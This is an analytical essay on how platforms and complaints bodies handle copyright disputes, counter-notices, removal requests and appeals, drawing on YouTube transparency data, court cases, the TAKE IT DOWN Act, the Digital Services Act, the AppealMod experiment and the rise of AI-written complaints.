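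Infringers do send false counter-notices, but the evidence for this is much thinner than Lumen's evidence on false takedown notices, and consists mainly of interviews, brief remarks in policy submissions and a few lawsuits.

The most specific figures in the interviews come from one rights holder, which had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two were correct, because the rights holder had made administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites, which the rights holder believed had responded because they knew it wouldn't sue them there. So most of the counter-notices in this sample were probably false, but all seven together contested fewer than one in a thousand notices.

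The U.S. Copyright Office received tens of thousands of written responses for its 2020 study, but only "a few rightsholders made passing assertions" that abusive counter-notices were a problem. Participants who discussed misrepresentation focused mostly on takedown notices. A representative of the online marketplace Etsy said at a hearing that people were also seeing fraud in counter-notices, but he gave no figures. Rights holders had good reason to give the study any strong evidence they had, so the lack of such evidence suggests that false counter-notices were a minor concern for them compared with the volume of infringement.

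In a case brought by Moonbug, a producer of children's videos, a jury awarded $10,000 for a false counter-notice, according to Vondran Legal.

The second set is weaker and gives little evidence of how often uploaders lie, because no defendant argued the other side. In March 2025 a federal court in California issued eight default judgments, against defendants who never answered, in favour of Viral DRM, an enforcement agency for videos of extreme weather. *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the court awarded $1 for each false counter-notice, or $16 in total. Viral DRM could not show that the counter-notices had harmed it, because there was no evidence that YouTube had put the videos back. The court also found Viral DRM's own paperwork so confused that it could not tell whether the cause was "sloppiness or something nefarious".

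The allegations in the third case, *Executive Lens v. Rapkin*, are still unproven. A YouTube user called The Exposer posted at least 31 videos that allegedly contained another channel's footage. YouTube removed 17 of them, and a lawyer named Rapkin filed counter-notices for all 17, allegedly without watching them. At least eight allegedly contained no commentary, which would weaken any claim to fair use. In March 2026 the court refused to dismiss the claim that the counter-notices were knowing misrepresentations. Goldman points out that courts have excused the ignorance of copyright owners who send huge numbers of automated notices without looking at the material.

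Part of the gap in the evidence may come from how people find abuse. Researchers can search Lumen's archive of takedown notices, while a false counter-notice may leave no public trace if the owner doesn't sue. YouTube publishes an abuse rate for takedown requests (6.17% through the webform in late 2023) but not for counter-notices. Its 75.8% rejection rate for counter-notices doesn't measure abuse, because it includes people who forgot to give an address. Still, a designer who makes counter-notices harder to file in order to stop pirates would be acting on a handful of cases, and would discourage people who already rarely reply to takedowns.

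### YouTube's dispute ladder

Most copyright disputes on YouTube begin outside section 512, in Content ID, which accounted for 99.48% of copyright actions on the site in 2025. When Content ID finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Rights holders chose to take the revenue for over 90% of claims that year, so the video usually stays up.

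The uploader can contest a claim in stages. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant, not YouTube, reviews the first dispute and any appeal. YouTube says this is because it doesn't know who licensed what to whom and can't determine whether an exception such as fair use applies. The table gives the number of cases at each stage for the just over one billion claims made from July to December 2023.

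| Stage | What the claimant must do | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Release or reinstate the claim within 30 days | 4,180,335 | 66% succeeded |
| Appeal | Release the claim or request removal within 7 days | 179,008 | 54% succeeded |
| Legal removal | File a valid removal request | 13,486 | Uploader may send a counter-notice |
| Counter-notice | Show evidence of legal action within 10 business days | 2,996 | Under 1% led to a lawsuit |

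A claimant who doesn't respond to a dispute or an appeal in time loses the claim, but one who uses all the time allowed can keep the dispute going for more than seven weeks. If the claim blocks the video, the uploader can skip the 30-day dispute stage and go straight to the appeal, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. This shortens the wait, but a claimant who rejects an appeal has to request the video's removal, so the uploader risks a copyright strike sooner, and three strikes can end a channel.

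TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Those who appealed after losing won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the video returns unless the claimant goes to court. Fewer than 1% of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

YouTube presents these success rates as evidence that the procedure works, but an uploader "wins" when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer, even if nobody judged the claim to be wrong. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a win for the uploader, though it accepts that the numbers disprove the common belief that claimants automatically reject every dispute.

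The 0.51% is harder to interpret. EFF argues that creators feel pressure from YouTube not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do. YouTube's own figures suggest that the later stages deter people. In late 2023, uploaders did not appeal 94% of the disputes they lost. When an appeal failed, they cancelled it or deleted the video 84% of the time, often during the seven days that some claimants allow before a removal takes effect and brings a strike. Some of these uploaders surely knew they had no case. Others may have had a good case but not wanted to risk the channel for one video, and the figures don't show how many were in each group.

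YouTube's dispute process also lets a claimant reinstate a bad claim without making any legal statement. The claimant has to file a legal document only at the appeal, and most uploaders give up before then. YouTube relies on restricting access to Content ID to keep out dishonest claimants, but this doesn't prevent careless claims. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own reference file, and the system then made claims against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA.

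### Where the advertising money goes

If the uploader and the claimant both want to earn money from a disputed video, YouTube keeps running ads and holds the revenue until the dispute ends. It then pays the revenue to whoever prevails, according to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*. This arrangement resists abuse well because neither side can collect money by dragging out the dispute, and viewers can still watch the video.

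However, revenue is held from the first day of the claim only if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim. If the uploader waits longer, revenue is held only from the day of the dispute, and the claimant receives the earlier money. The same deadline applies again after a claimant reinstates a claim.

Suppose a new video earns $200 a day for ten days and then almost nothing. The claim arrives on the first day, but the uploader is travelling and doesn't dispute it until after the tenth. By then the claimant has the $2,000 and only the small later earnings are in the holding account, so the uploader gains very little by winning the dispute. A dishonest claimant could make money this way by targeting new videos and releasing every claim that an uploader contests. Holding the revenue for 30 days, whether or not anyone disputes the claim, would prevent most of this, but honest rights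 holders would be paid a month later.

### A rule for interim status

The DMCA keeps disputed material down for at least ten business days, however weak the claim. A service that is free to decide whether material stays up during a dispute can compare two possible mistakes, leaving infringing material up and keeping lawful material down. Let *q* be the chance that the claim is valid, *H* the daily harm from the first mistake, and *L* the daily loss from the second.

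If the service leaves the material up, it does harm only when the claim is valid, so the expected harm per day is *qH*. If it takes the material down, it causes a loss only when the claim is invalid, so the expected loss per day is (1 − *q*)*L*. The service should therefore keep the material up when

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*L*.

In an invented example, the claim has a 70% chance of being valid (*q*), the daily harm from infringement is 10 (*H*) and the daily loss from a wrongful removal is 30 (*L*). Keeping the material up causes an average loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7 a day, and taking it down causes an average loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9. The service should keep it up, even though the claim is probably valid. Removal is better only when *q* exceeds *L*/(*H* + *L*), which is 75% here.

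This is why a single interim status for every dispute works badly. An old holiday video with a song in the background does little harm if it stays up for another two weeks, but a pirated stream of a football match does nearly all its harm before the match ends. For material like the stream, or a campaign video shortly before a vote, a service should set the interim status using the total harm and loss over the likely length of the dispute, not a daily average.

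The service can also change *H* and *L* instead of choosing between them. If it holds the advertising money during the dispute, the video can stay up with less harm to an owner who would have been content with the revenue. This works for a song in a vlog, but not for a film that the studio wants people to pay to see.

*q* is hard to estimate because it depends on how people respond to the rule. If the service restores everything as soon as it receives a counter-notice, pirates will learn to send one. In the invented example, if enough of them do this to raise *q* from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected harm is 8 from keeping the material up and 6 from removing it, so removal becomes the better choice. A service should therefore estimate *q* from the evidence in each dispute, such as a licence or the filer's record, and check its estimates against how similar disputes ended. It should also avoid using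 its own legal risk as *H*, since a host that counts only harm to itself will nearly always remove the material.

### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

For some material, *H* is so large that removal makes sense even when the claim is doubtful. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, which has no counter-notice. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

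Copyright law had left many victims without a remedy. The U.S. Copyright Office advises that a person who appears in a photograph but didn't take it is most likely not the copyright owner, and so can't send a takedown notice. Speed matters because other people can save and repost an image within hours, and a later decision can't undo that. A counter-notice modeled on section 512(g) would also let the poster get the image restored unless the victim sued, which would put the cost and exposure of a court case on the victim.

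The rule for interim status supports fast removal here. If we assume, for illustration, a daily harm of 1,000 and the same loss of 30 as before, the service should remove the image even if the request has only a 3% chance of being valid.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of safeguards. The digital rights groups EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that people would use the procedure against lawful material, and that platforms with 48 hours to act would remove it without checking. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The requester must state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but not under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no equivalent of section 512(f) for false requests. It protects platforms that remove material in good faith, while a platform that wrongly leaves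 an image up faces enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims and had long wanted sharing such images to be a federal crime, also considered the removal procedure too open to misuse.

Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026. The Act doesn't require them to publish how many requests they receive or how many prove false, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the critics were right. The lack of a counter-notice makes this harder, because uploaders have no formal way to report a false request.

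A platform may have good reason to remove an image before reviewing the request, but it should still review the removal afterwards. It could keep the image down, let the uploader object and have staff check whether the image is intimate, without contacting the person who asked for its removal or disclosing anything about them. This would catch the crudest abuse, such as a request against a news photograph of a clothed politician, and would place very little burden on genuine victims. Disputes about consent are harder to review, because the evidence may be private and an abuser could use the review to keep harassing the victim, so in those cases it is safer to leave the image down.

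## Deciding who may file and checking who they are

A service cannot reasonably require a victim of image abuse to build a record of good requests before it acts on her first one, so some forms have to be open to anyone. That also lets in impersonators and firms that sell removals. Services often reserve faster or more powerful tools for people they have some reason to trust, and a designer has to decide what earns that trust and how much proof of identity to require.

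### YouTube's three tools

YouTube gives claimants more powerful tools as they show more need and a better record. Anyone with an account can request removals through the public webform. The Copyright Match Tool finds likely copies of a claimant's videos and lets the claimant decide what to do about each one. It is open to creators who share in YouTube's advertising revenue. Since October 2021, anyone who has sent one valid removal request can also use it, but they see only new copies of videos they have already had removed.

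YouTube reserves Content ID for applicants who can show that they need automated matching, understand copyright and have the staff to run the system. As evidence, it mainly looks for a history of complete and valid requests, and a rejected applicant can try again after 90 days. YouTube reviews its partners regularly and can move them to a less powerful tool. In 2025, 295,531 rights holders used the webform and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, but only 4,454 used Content ID, according to TorrentFreak.

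YouTube tightly limits access to Content ID because one bad filing can do so much damage. A bad reference file, the recording Content ID compares uploads against, can produce claims on thousands of videos, while a false webform request removes a handful at most. YouTube's staff look for faulty files and ask the partner to correct or withdraw them. If the partner doesn't answer, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim that came from it. Other services should also release all claims that came from a faulty file, because this helps uploaders who never disputed them.

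Graded access is hard on small owners whose work is often copied. A musician with one popular song may not qualify for Content ID. YouTube directs such people to service providers, companies that have Content ID access and manage rights for others.

### What the abuse rates show

YouTube (2021) gave the first abuse rates for its removal tools, and the rest of the table comes from its later reports. The restricted tools are the Copyright Match Tool and the Enterprise Webform. The Enterprise Webform is a bulk version of the public form, offered to Content ID partners and a few anti-piracy firms.

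| Period | Public webform | Restricted removal tools | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | Over 8% | 0.2% or lower | More than 30 times |
| January–June 2022 | Over 5% | 0.3% or lower | More than 20 times |
| July–December 2022 | Over 5% | 0.5% or lower | More than 10 times |
| July–December 2023 | 6.17% | Match Tool 0.96%, Enterprise Webform 0.00% | More than 10 times |
| 2025 | Over 6% | Not stated separately | More than 10 times |

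YouTube counts a request as abuse when its reviewers reject it as a likely false claim of ownership. The abuse rates therefore include only failed attempts, and a fraud that fools the reviewers counts as an ordinary removal. The comparison also leaves out Content ID, which accounts for nearly all copyright actions on the site, because YouTube publishes no abuse rate for it.

Much of the gap in abuse rates between open and restricted tools could come from differences in who uses each one, so a gap of tenfold or more does not show that vetting cuts abuse by that much. Suppose a service has one open form, which receives 1,000 honest requests from individuals, 60 false ones from fraudsters and 50,000 honest ones from ten film studios. The abuse rate is 0.12%. The service then moves the studios to a restricted tool. The open form's rate rises to 5.7% and the restricted tool's rate is zero, although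 the service still receives the same 60 false requests.

Vetting probably has some effect, since a studio that could lose its access has a reason to be careful. The closest thing to a test came in October 2021, when YouTube opened the Copyright Match Tool to anyone with one valid request. The tool's abuse rate was at most 0.2% before the change and 0.96% by late 2023, while the Enterprise Webform's rate stayed near zero. This suggests one valid request is too weak a requirement, although YouTube may also have become better at spotting abuse. A service could get a clearer answer by granting access to some borderline applicants at random and counting the false requests per person.

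A filer's track record is also unreliable if reviewers miss false requests, which then count as valid and help the filer get a better tool. Few uploaders send counter-notices, so a service shouldn't assume that an uncontested request is correct. It should base a filer's record on a random sample of requests that its own staff have examined.

Even careful vetting of a filer is weak evidence that a particular claim is valid. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of partners' manual Content ID claims in 2024 and 0.54% of their automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The difference may arise because partners use manual claims for harder cases, but it is still a reason to keep checking claims after admitting the claimant.

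Some of those checks take little effort. Novaknown points out that Media Nov Records was about a year old when it claimed Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording. A company can buy rights to older music, so the dates don't prove that the claim was false, but they justify asking for a contract before removing the video.

### How MediaMuv got in

Fraudsters can get around the vetting altogether. In the United States, Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv to collect royalties on other people's music. They falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Teran pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 70 months in prison, and Batista was sentenced to 46 months.

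MediaMuv never had its own Content ID account but worked through a trusted company that did, as TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* explains. MediaMuv declared the songs its own, and the intermediary enforced the claims and paid out more than $20.7 million over almost four years, according to TorrentFreak (2021). The men behind MediaMuv also used forged documents to persuade YouTube and the intermediary.

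YouTube had vetted the intermediary, but the false claims came from the intermediary's client. Intermediaries let small musicians use Content ID, so barring them would shut out those musicians along with the fraudsters. A better remedy is to hold intermediaries responsible for their clients' catalogues and to check a sample of those catalogues.

The sample can be small. If a tenth of a catalogue is stolen, a random sample of 30 songs will include at least one stolen song about 96% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A check of MediaMuv's catalogue would have found a stolen song much sooner. But the checker has to contact the artists independently, since a forger can supply convincing papers for any song on the list. The service could also hold a new client's first few months of revenue. That would have mattered in MediaMuv's case, because the court ordered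 only $3.3 million in restitution after hundreds of artists came forward, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

### ANI and the price of a withdrawn strike

Checking ownership wouldn't help against a claimant who owns the material and uses the threat of a ban to negotiate. Asian News International (ANI), a large Indian news agency, supplies footage that many YouTubers use in political commentary. The Reporters' Collective's *ANI Finds Business Niche In Copyright Claims Against YouTubers*, an investigation from May 2025, describes a commentator who received more than three copyright strikes from ANI at once and had seven days to save his channel. ANI asked for between 1.5 and 1.8 million rupees (roughly $18,000 to $21,000) in penalties and licence fees. He paid, and ANI withdrew the strikes and gave him a year's access to its material.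 Kar's *ANI Shares with Court* reports that ANI later filed contracts in court with charges of up to 4.5 million rupees a year.

ANI replied that enforcing its copyright was lawful protection of its property, "not extortion". Some of the YouTubers admitted using its clips heavily enough that Indian law might not excuse it. Others said they had received strikes for clips of under ten or thirty seconds. When the YouTuber Mohak Mangal accused ANI of extortion in a video, the Delhi High Court found his language defamatory and said the video had to come down, as Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court says YouTuber Mohak Mangal must take down video* reports.

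If ANI's claims are valid, it isn't gaming the procedure, however high its prices. But the procedure gives it far more bargaining power than the value of the clips would. One creator told the reporters about a channel earning 5 to 6 million rupees in an average year. Suppose such a creator thinks there is a 40% chance of losing a dispute, and with it a year's income of 5 million. The expected loss is 2 million rupees, so paying ANI 1.8 million makes sense even for someone who will probably win.

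YouTube could reduce this pressure and still remove infringing videos. Ravish Kumar, a journalist with 13.2 million subscribers, suggested that YouTube remove the disputed video but keep the channel open until the proper authority has ruled. A more limited change would be to count strikes that arrive together as one, because the uploader had no chance to learn from the first. Persistent pirates would keep their channels a little longer.

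In at least one case, YouTube challenged a notice from ANI and asked the agency to consider fair use, according to The Reporters' Collective's *YouTube Says it Doesn’t Judge Claims of Copyright Violation*. It is unclear why YouTube scrutinized that notice more than others.

Indian judges have also begun to limit the tactic. ANI sued the news outlet Dynamite News over nine videos, and the outlet agreed to remove them. ANI then went directly to YouTube about eight older videos and got the channel blocked a second time. In October 2025 the Delhi High Court expressed "undisguised displeasure" and refused to let the block return. Sulaiman (2025), in *Injunction or Copyright Strike*, welcomes the result but considers the reasoning weak, because the earlier order covered only the nine videos and the court didn't define what it meant by acting fairly.

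In February 2026 the same court considered groundless threats of infringement proceedings. The broadcaster TV9 had brought the case after several agencies filed strikes over disaster footage. *A New Shield for the “Strike” Era* argues that the order makes it harder for a claimant to escape liability for a groundless strike by filing a token lawsuit.

### What identity checks cost

YouTube lists four common types of abuser: impersonators, reputation managers, competitors and people who backdate copies. An identity check works best against impersonators. A competitor can file a false claim under their real name, and a reputation manager can pay to use someone else's. If a borrowed passport costs $100, a reputation manager who charges $3,000 per removal will treat it as a business expense.

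The same identity check can harm honest people much more than dishonest ones. Someone who reports a stalker's posts may be in danger if the service passes on her name, and so may an uploader whose counter-notice reveals their address. The Digital Services Act handles this fairly well. Under the Act, platforms normally ask people who report illegal content for a name and email address, except when the report concerns child sexual abuse. They disclose who filed a report to the person who posted the content only where strictly necessary.

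A document check also shuts out people without valid papers, such as some refugees, and hinders anyone whose papers don't show the name they use. These people may be more likely than most to need an appeal, because an automated identity system has already failed to recognise them.

The service then has to protect whatever it collects. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service, according to Fortune (2026). Discord said that a contractor, 5CA, had used the images to review age-related appeals, and blamed it for the breach. The privacy company Proton reports that 5CA denied both handling IDs for Discord and being hacked, and that the hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos. The victims couldn't easily tell who had held their documents or how many were stolen.

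Discord now asks for fewer documents. In September 2026 it announced that more than 90% of users would not have to confirm their age, because it estimates their age group from signals such as how long an account has existed. The risk remains for people whose age group Discord can't estimate or whom it wrongly takes for children. Under the plan described in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), they must scan their faces or upload an ID to avoid a teenager's restrictions. A service that needs a document for an appeal should delete the image as soon as a reviewer has decided, and keep only the result.

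An appeal channel often doesn't need a separate identity check. A person appealing the removal of their own post only has to show that they control the account, and logging in normally does that. Someone who demands the removal of another person's work should have to prove more, and so should someone seeking verified access to an AI model's restricted abilities.

### Pseudonyms and identity held elsewhere

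A service can hold people responsible for what they file without knowing their names. It can let them file under a pseudonym if they keep the same account and build a record on it. New accounts might be limited to one pending removal request at a time, with full human review, while established accounts get faster handling and higher limits. A filer who lies then risks losing privileges that took time to earn.

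This deters a false filing when

*pV* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the service catches it, *V* is the value of the account's standing and *G* is the gain from the lie. If the service catches 30% of false requests and an agency earns $3,000 for each success, the standing has to be worth more than $10,000. Few pseudonymous accounts are worth that much. Persistent accounts should therefore work against petty feuds and casual spam, but not against paid removals unless the service also lowers *G*, for example by limiting what a new account can remove. A film studio's Content ID access is worth far more, which may be one reason that large partners behave well. MediaMuv had no such access of its own to lose.

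Another option is for a separate organisation, such as a lawyers' association or a victims' charity, to check and hold the filer's identity. It would give the service a code confirming that the person is real and reachable. Each person's code would stay the same on a given service, so that a banned filer couldn't return under a new name, but would differ between services, so that the services couldn't combine their records. The organisation would accept legal papers for the person and reveal the name only if a court ordered it.

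This resembles the proxy that one service suggested for people who send counter-notices. But it creates another store of sensitive records, and the Discord case shows the risk of relying on contractors. The organisation should keep a name and contact address, not a passport scan. It would also need funding that doesn't depend on how many people it approves.

### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

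Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which filers get priority. Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first and decide without undue delay. An organisation, but not an individual, can apply to the regulator in its own country. It must show that it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of any online platform, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. The platform still decides whether the content is illegal, so removal isn't automatic.

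The independence test requires only that trusted flaggers be independent of platforms, so an industry association can become one and report material that harms its own members' business. This is sensible, since such groups often know their field best, but it means regulators need to watch for the kind of pressure ANI's critics describe.

A flagger can lose the status in these steps:

1. A platform that receives a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger reports this to the regulator, with evidence.
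2. If the regulator finds legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the status during the investigation.
3. The regulator lets the flagger respond to its findings.
4. If the flagger no longer meets the conditions, the regulator revokes the status.

The regulator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from someone else, such as a publisher whose articles a flagger keeps reporting. Suspension limits the damage while the facts are unclear, and the flagger can still file ordinary notices.

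The weak point is detecting inaccurate flaggers, because a platform that removes whatever a trusted flagger reports, without looking closely, will have no evidence of inaccuracy to send to regulators. Flaggers must publish yearly reports listing their notices by platform, type of content and action taken, but they don't have to say how many removals the platform later reversed. Regulators could ask for that number, and platforms could recheck a random sample of each flagger's successful notices, including ones nobody appealed.

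## Setting the cost of an appeal

Knowing who sent an appeal doesn't reduce the work of reviewing it. A banned user can write one sentence in a few seconds, but a moderator may have to read the user's past posts, ask questions and wait for replies. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that Reddit's volunteer moderators described this imbalance, and that one had asked a banned user for at least 200 words as a sign of good faith. Moderators across Reddit banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. If 5% of them appealed, volunteers would face about 250,000 appeals.

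A service can shift some of this work to appellants by adding friction, but people with a good case may then give up too.

### The AppealMod experiment

Atreja and colleagues built a bot that answered each appeal with a link to a form. It hid the appeal from moderators until the user had completed the form, which asked the user to:

- copy out the reason given in the ban message;
- explain the broken rule in their own words;
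- describe what they had done and why;
- say whether and how they would behave differently;
- pick out, from five sample comments, the ones that the community should allow.

Users who finished took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds. A moderator then read the answers and made the decision.

The researchers tested the bot from April to August 2022 on r/pics, a photo-sharing community with over 29 million members. They randomly assigned 880 appellants to either the usual process or the form. The moderators had agreed to the experiment, but the users didn't know about it.

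| | Usual process | AppealMod form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals submitted | 58 | 57 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70% of the people who were sent the form gave up, and about 91% of the toxic appeals in that group never reached a moderator. Moderators granted nearly as many appeals as under the usual process. If the form had no effect on that number, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 55% of the time. Of the appellants who completed the form, 80% got an answer, compared with 60% under the usual process.

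People with weak appeals were more likely to give up. A statistical model trained on 6,543 earlier appeals predicted, from a user's first message, whether moderators would grant the appeal. Among users who received the form, a ten-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of success increased the odds of completing the form by about 40%.

### Who gave up

The similar number of successful appeals is weaker evidence than it looks, because moderators granted only 90 in total. A 95% confidence interval for the form's effect on the success rate ranges from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. The success rate under the usual process was 11%, so the form could have prevented as many as half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded.

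The kinds of users who succeeded may also have differed between groups. Moderators knew more about the users who completed the form and replied to more of them, so they may have granted some appeals they would otherwise have ignored. Those extra successes could hide the loss of deserving users who gave up.

Of the 311 people who gave up, 259 had written nothing that the researchers' software classed as toxic. Atreja and colleagues suggest that some were spam bots, while others may have found a form in English difficult. The researchers collected no demographic information, so they couldn't check whether the form excluded some groups more than others.

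The form also suits people who broke a rule and regret it. Moderators told the researchers they were more likely to grant appeals from users who apologised, but someone banned by mistake has nothing to apologise for. A better form would let users answer "I didn't do this" and give their evidence.

In an earlier three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, so the researchers added the question about copying out the reason. In 4 of the pilot's 88 cases, the ban message gave no reason, and the final version sent such appeals straight to moderators. Other services should do the same, because users can't contest a reason they haven't been given.

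### When a cost separates good appeals from bad

Let *p* be a person's chance of winning an appeal, *B* the value of winning and *c* the cost of filing. The person pays *c* whatever happens and gains *B* only by winning, so the expected gain from appealing is *pB* − *c*. Appealing is worthwhile when

*pB* > *c*.

Consider three invented people who have lost their accounts:

- A wronged user has a 60% chance of winning, because reviewers make mistakes, and values the account at $50. The appeal is worth 0.6 × $50 = $30.
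- An insincere user broke the rules and knows it. With a 5% chance of recovering a $50 account, the appeal is worth $2.50.
- A fraudulent seller also has a 5% chance, but the account would bring in another $2,000 from customers. The appeal is worth $100.

Any cost between $2.50 and $30 deters the insincere user but not the wronged one. The seller still appeals, and deterring the seller would take a cost of over $100, more than three times what the wronged user would pay. A cost filters people by how much an appeal is worth to them, which matches the merit of their cases only when they have similar amounts at stake. Users on r/pics probably came close to meeting that condition, since a banned user there mainly loses the chance to post and comment.

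The same form can also cost people different amounts. A fluent writer who values their time at $24 an hour and finishes in five minutes spends about $2 worth of time. Someone who values their time at the same rate but needs an hour and a half to understand the questions and write in a second language spends $36 worth, and so gives up on an appeal worth $30.

People also decide whether to appeal based on how likely they think they are to succeed. A wronged user who assumes that nobody reads appeals may put their chance at 5%, and will then give up as easily as the insincere user. Publishing how often appeals succeed could bring some of these wronged users back without making appeals easier to file for everyone else.

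### What AI does to the cost of writing

Atreja and colleagues chose open questions for the AppealMod experiment partly because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. The experiment ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a user can now paste the ban message into a chatbot and get a thoughtful apology within seconds.

Suppose AI reduces the time cost of an appeal from $10 to ten cents. All three people in the example now appeal. If AI's polished writing also doubles the insincere user's chance of success to 10%, that user's appeal is worth $5 instead of $2.50. But AI also makes it possible for the person who would have needed an hour and a half for the form to appeal.

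Complaints bodies already receive AI-written submissions. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in the year to June 2025, according to Dynamic Business. It received 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year, according to the commission's *General Manager statement* (2026).

The tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, tried using ChatGPT to prepare an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement. It took less than ten minutes, although ChatGPT invented parts of the story (iTnews, *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*). *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% of applicants the tribunal surveyed admitted using AI, and that tribunal members estimated the true figure was closer to 50%.

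These figures don't show how many people would have applied without AI. The tribunal's long shift from collective disputes to individual ones also began before chatbots became common. Still, AI may encourage weak claims as well as making them easier to write. Zoe Bright, a tribunal official, said that AI tools can give people "unrealistically optimistic predictions" about their chances and likely compensation. If a chatbot tells the insincere user that an appeal has a 40% chance of success, the appeal seems worth $20, and even the old $10 cost would no longer deter them.

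AI can also send people to a complaints body they had never heard of. Complaints handled by the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490 (European Ombudsman, 2026). The office believes this was partly because AI tools suggested the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Some of those people presumably had good complaints but had not known where to take them.

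Long AI-written submissions create more work for reviewers even when the number of cases stays the same. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. When its staff reviewed a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to their initial assessments appeared to be written by AI or with heavy help from it (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*). In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Some submissions cite invented laws or past decisions, which staff have to check.

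A length limit would reduce this work, as long as people could still attach evidence. Banning AI would be a mistake because, as Harris points out, AI helps some vulnerable people and people with neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened to them.

Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people who use generative AI in their documents to disclose it and verify the content (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). Verification restores some of the effort that AI removed, but mainly for honest applicants, because dishonest ones can falsely claim to have checked unless staff test a sample.

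### Fees and refundable deposits

AI doesn't reduce a filing fee, but a small fee may not deter people with a lot to gain. According to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*, the Fair Work Commission charges A$89.70, which it can waive for hardship, and applications still surged. HFW also describes a business model attributed to some paid agents, who expect employers to settle at a compulsory meeting rather than risk court. Even a claim with almost no chance in court can be worth more than the fee if the other side will pay to end the dispute.

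A refundable deposit is easier on people with strong cases than a fee, because they usually get it back. If the service returns a deposit *D* after a successful appeal, the appellant loses it with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving aside the cost of writing, appealing is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

The highest deposit worth risking is therefore *pB*/(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to the three invented people and shows how the wronged user's result would change if reviewers became more accurate.

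| Appellant | Chance of winning | Value of winning | Highest fee worth paying | Highest deposit worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wronged user | 60% | $50 | $30 | $75 |
| Wronged user with better reviewers | 70% | $50 | $35 | $117 |
| Insincere user | 5% | $50 | $2.50 | $2.63 |
| Fraudulent seller | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $105 |

With the original reviewers, no single deposit is both low enough that the wronged user still appeals and high enough to deter the seller, but a deposit of $110 works with the better reviewers. A service should therefore improve its reviews before it asks for deposits, or it will mostly be taking money from people it has already wronged.

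Even a well-chosen deposit shuts out people who can't spare $110 or can't pay online. The calculation also assumes that people care only about the average result, but someone on a tight budget has good reason not to appeal if there is a 30% chance of losing a week's food money.

From April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service charged professional representatives, such as claims management companies and law firms, £250 for each case after the first ten in a year, and refunded £175 if it upheld the complaint. Consumers who complain directly still pay nothing. A representative whose chance of winning is *p* pays an average of £250 − £175*p* per charged case, or about £206 at a 25% chance and £119 at 75%.

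As a result, cases from representatives fell from 85,230 to 7,117 in a year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*. Representatives abandoned 1% of their cases, down from 19%, and the service upheld 37%, up from 25%. These figures exclude complaints about car-finance commission, which had fallen for other reasons after the financial regulator paused their handling.

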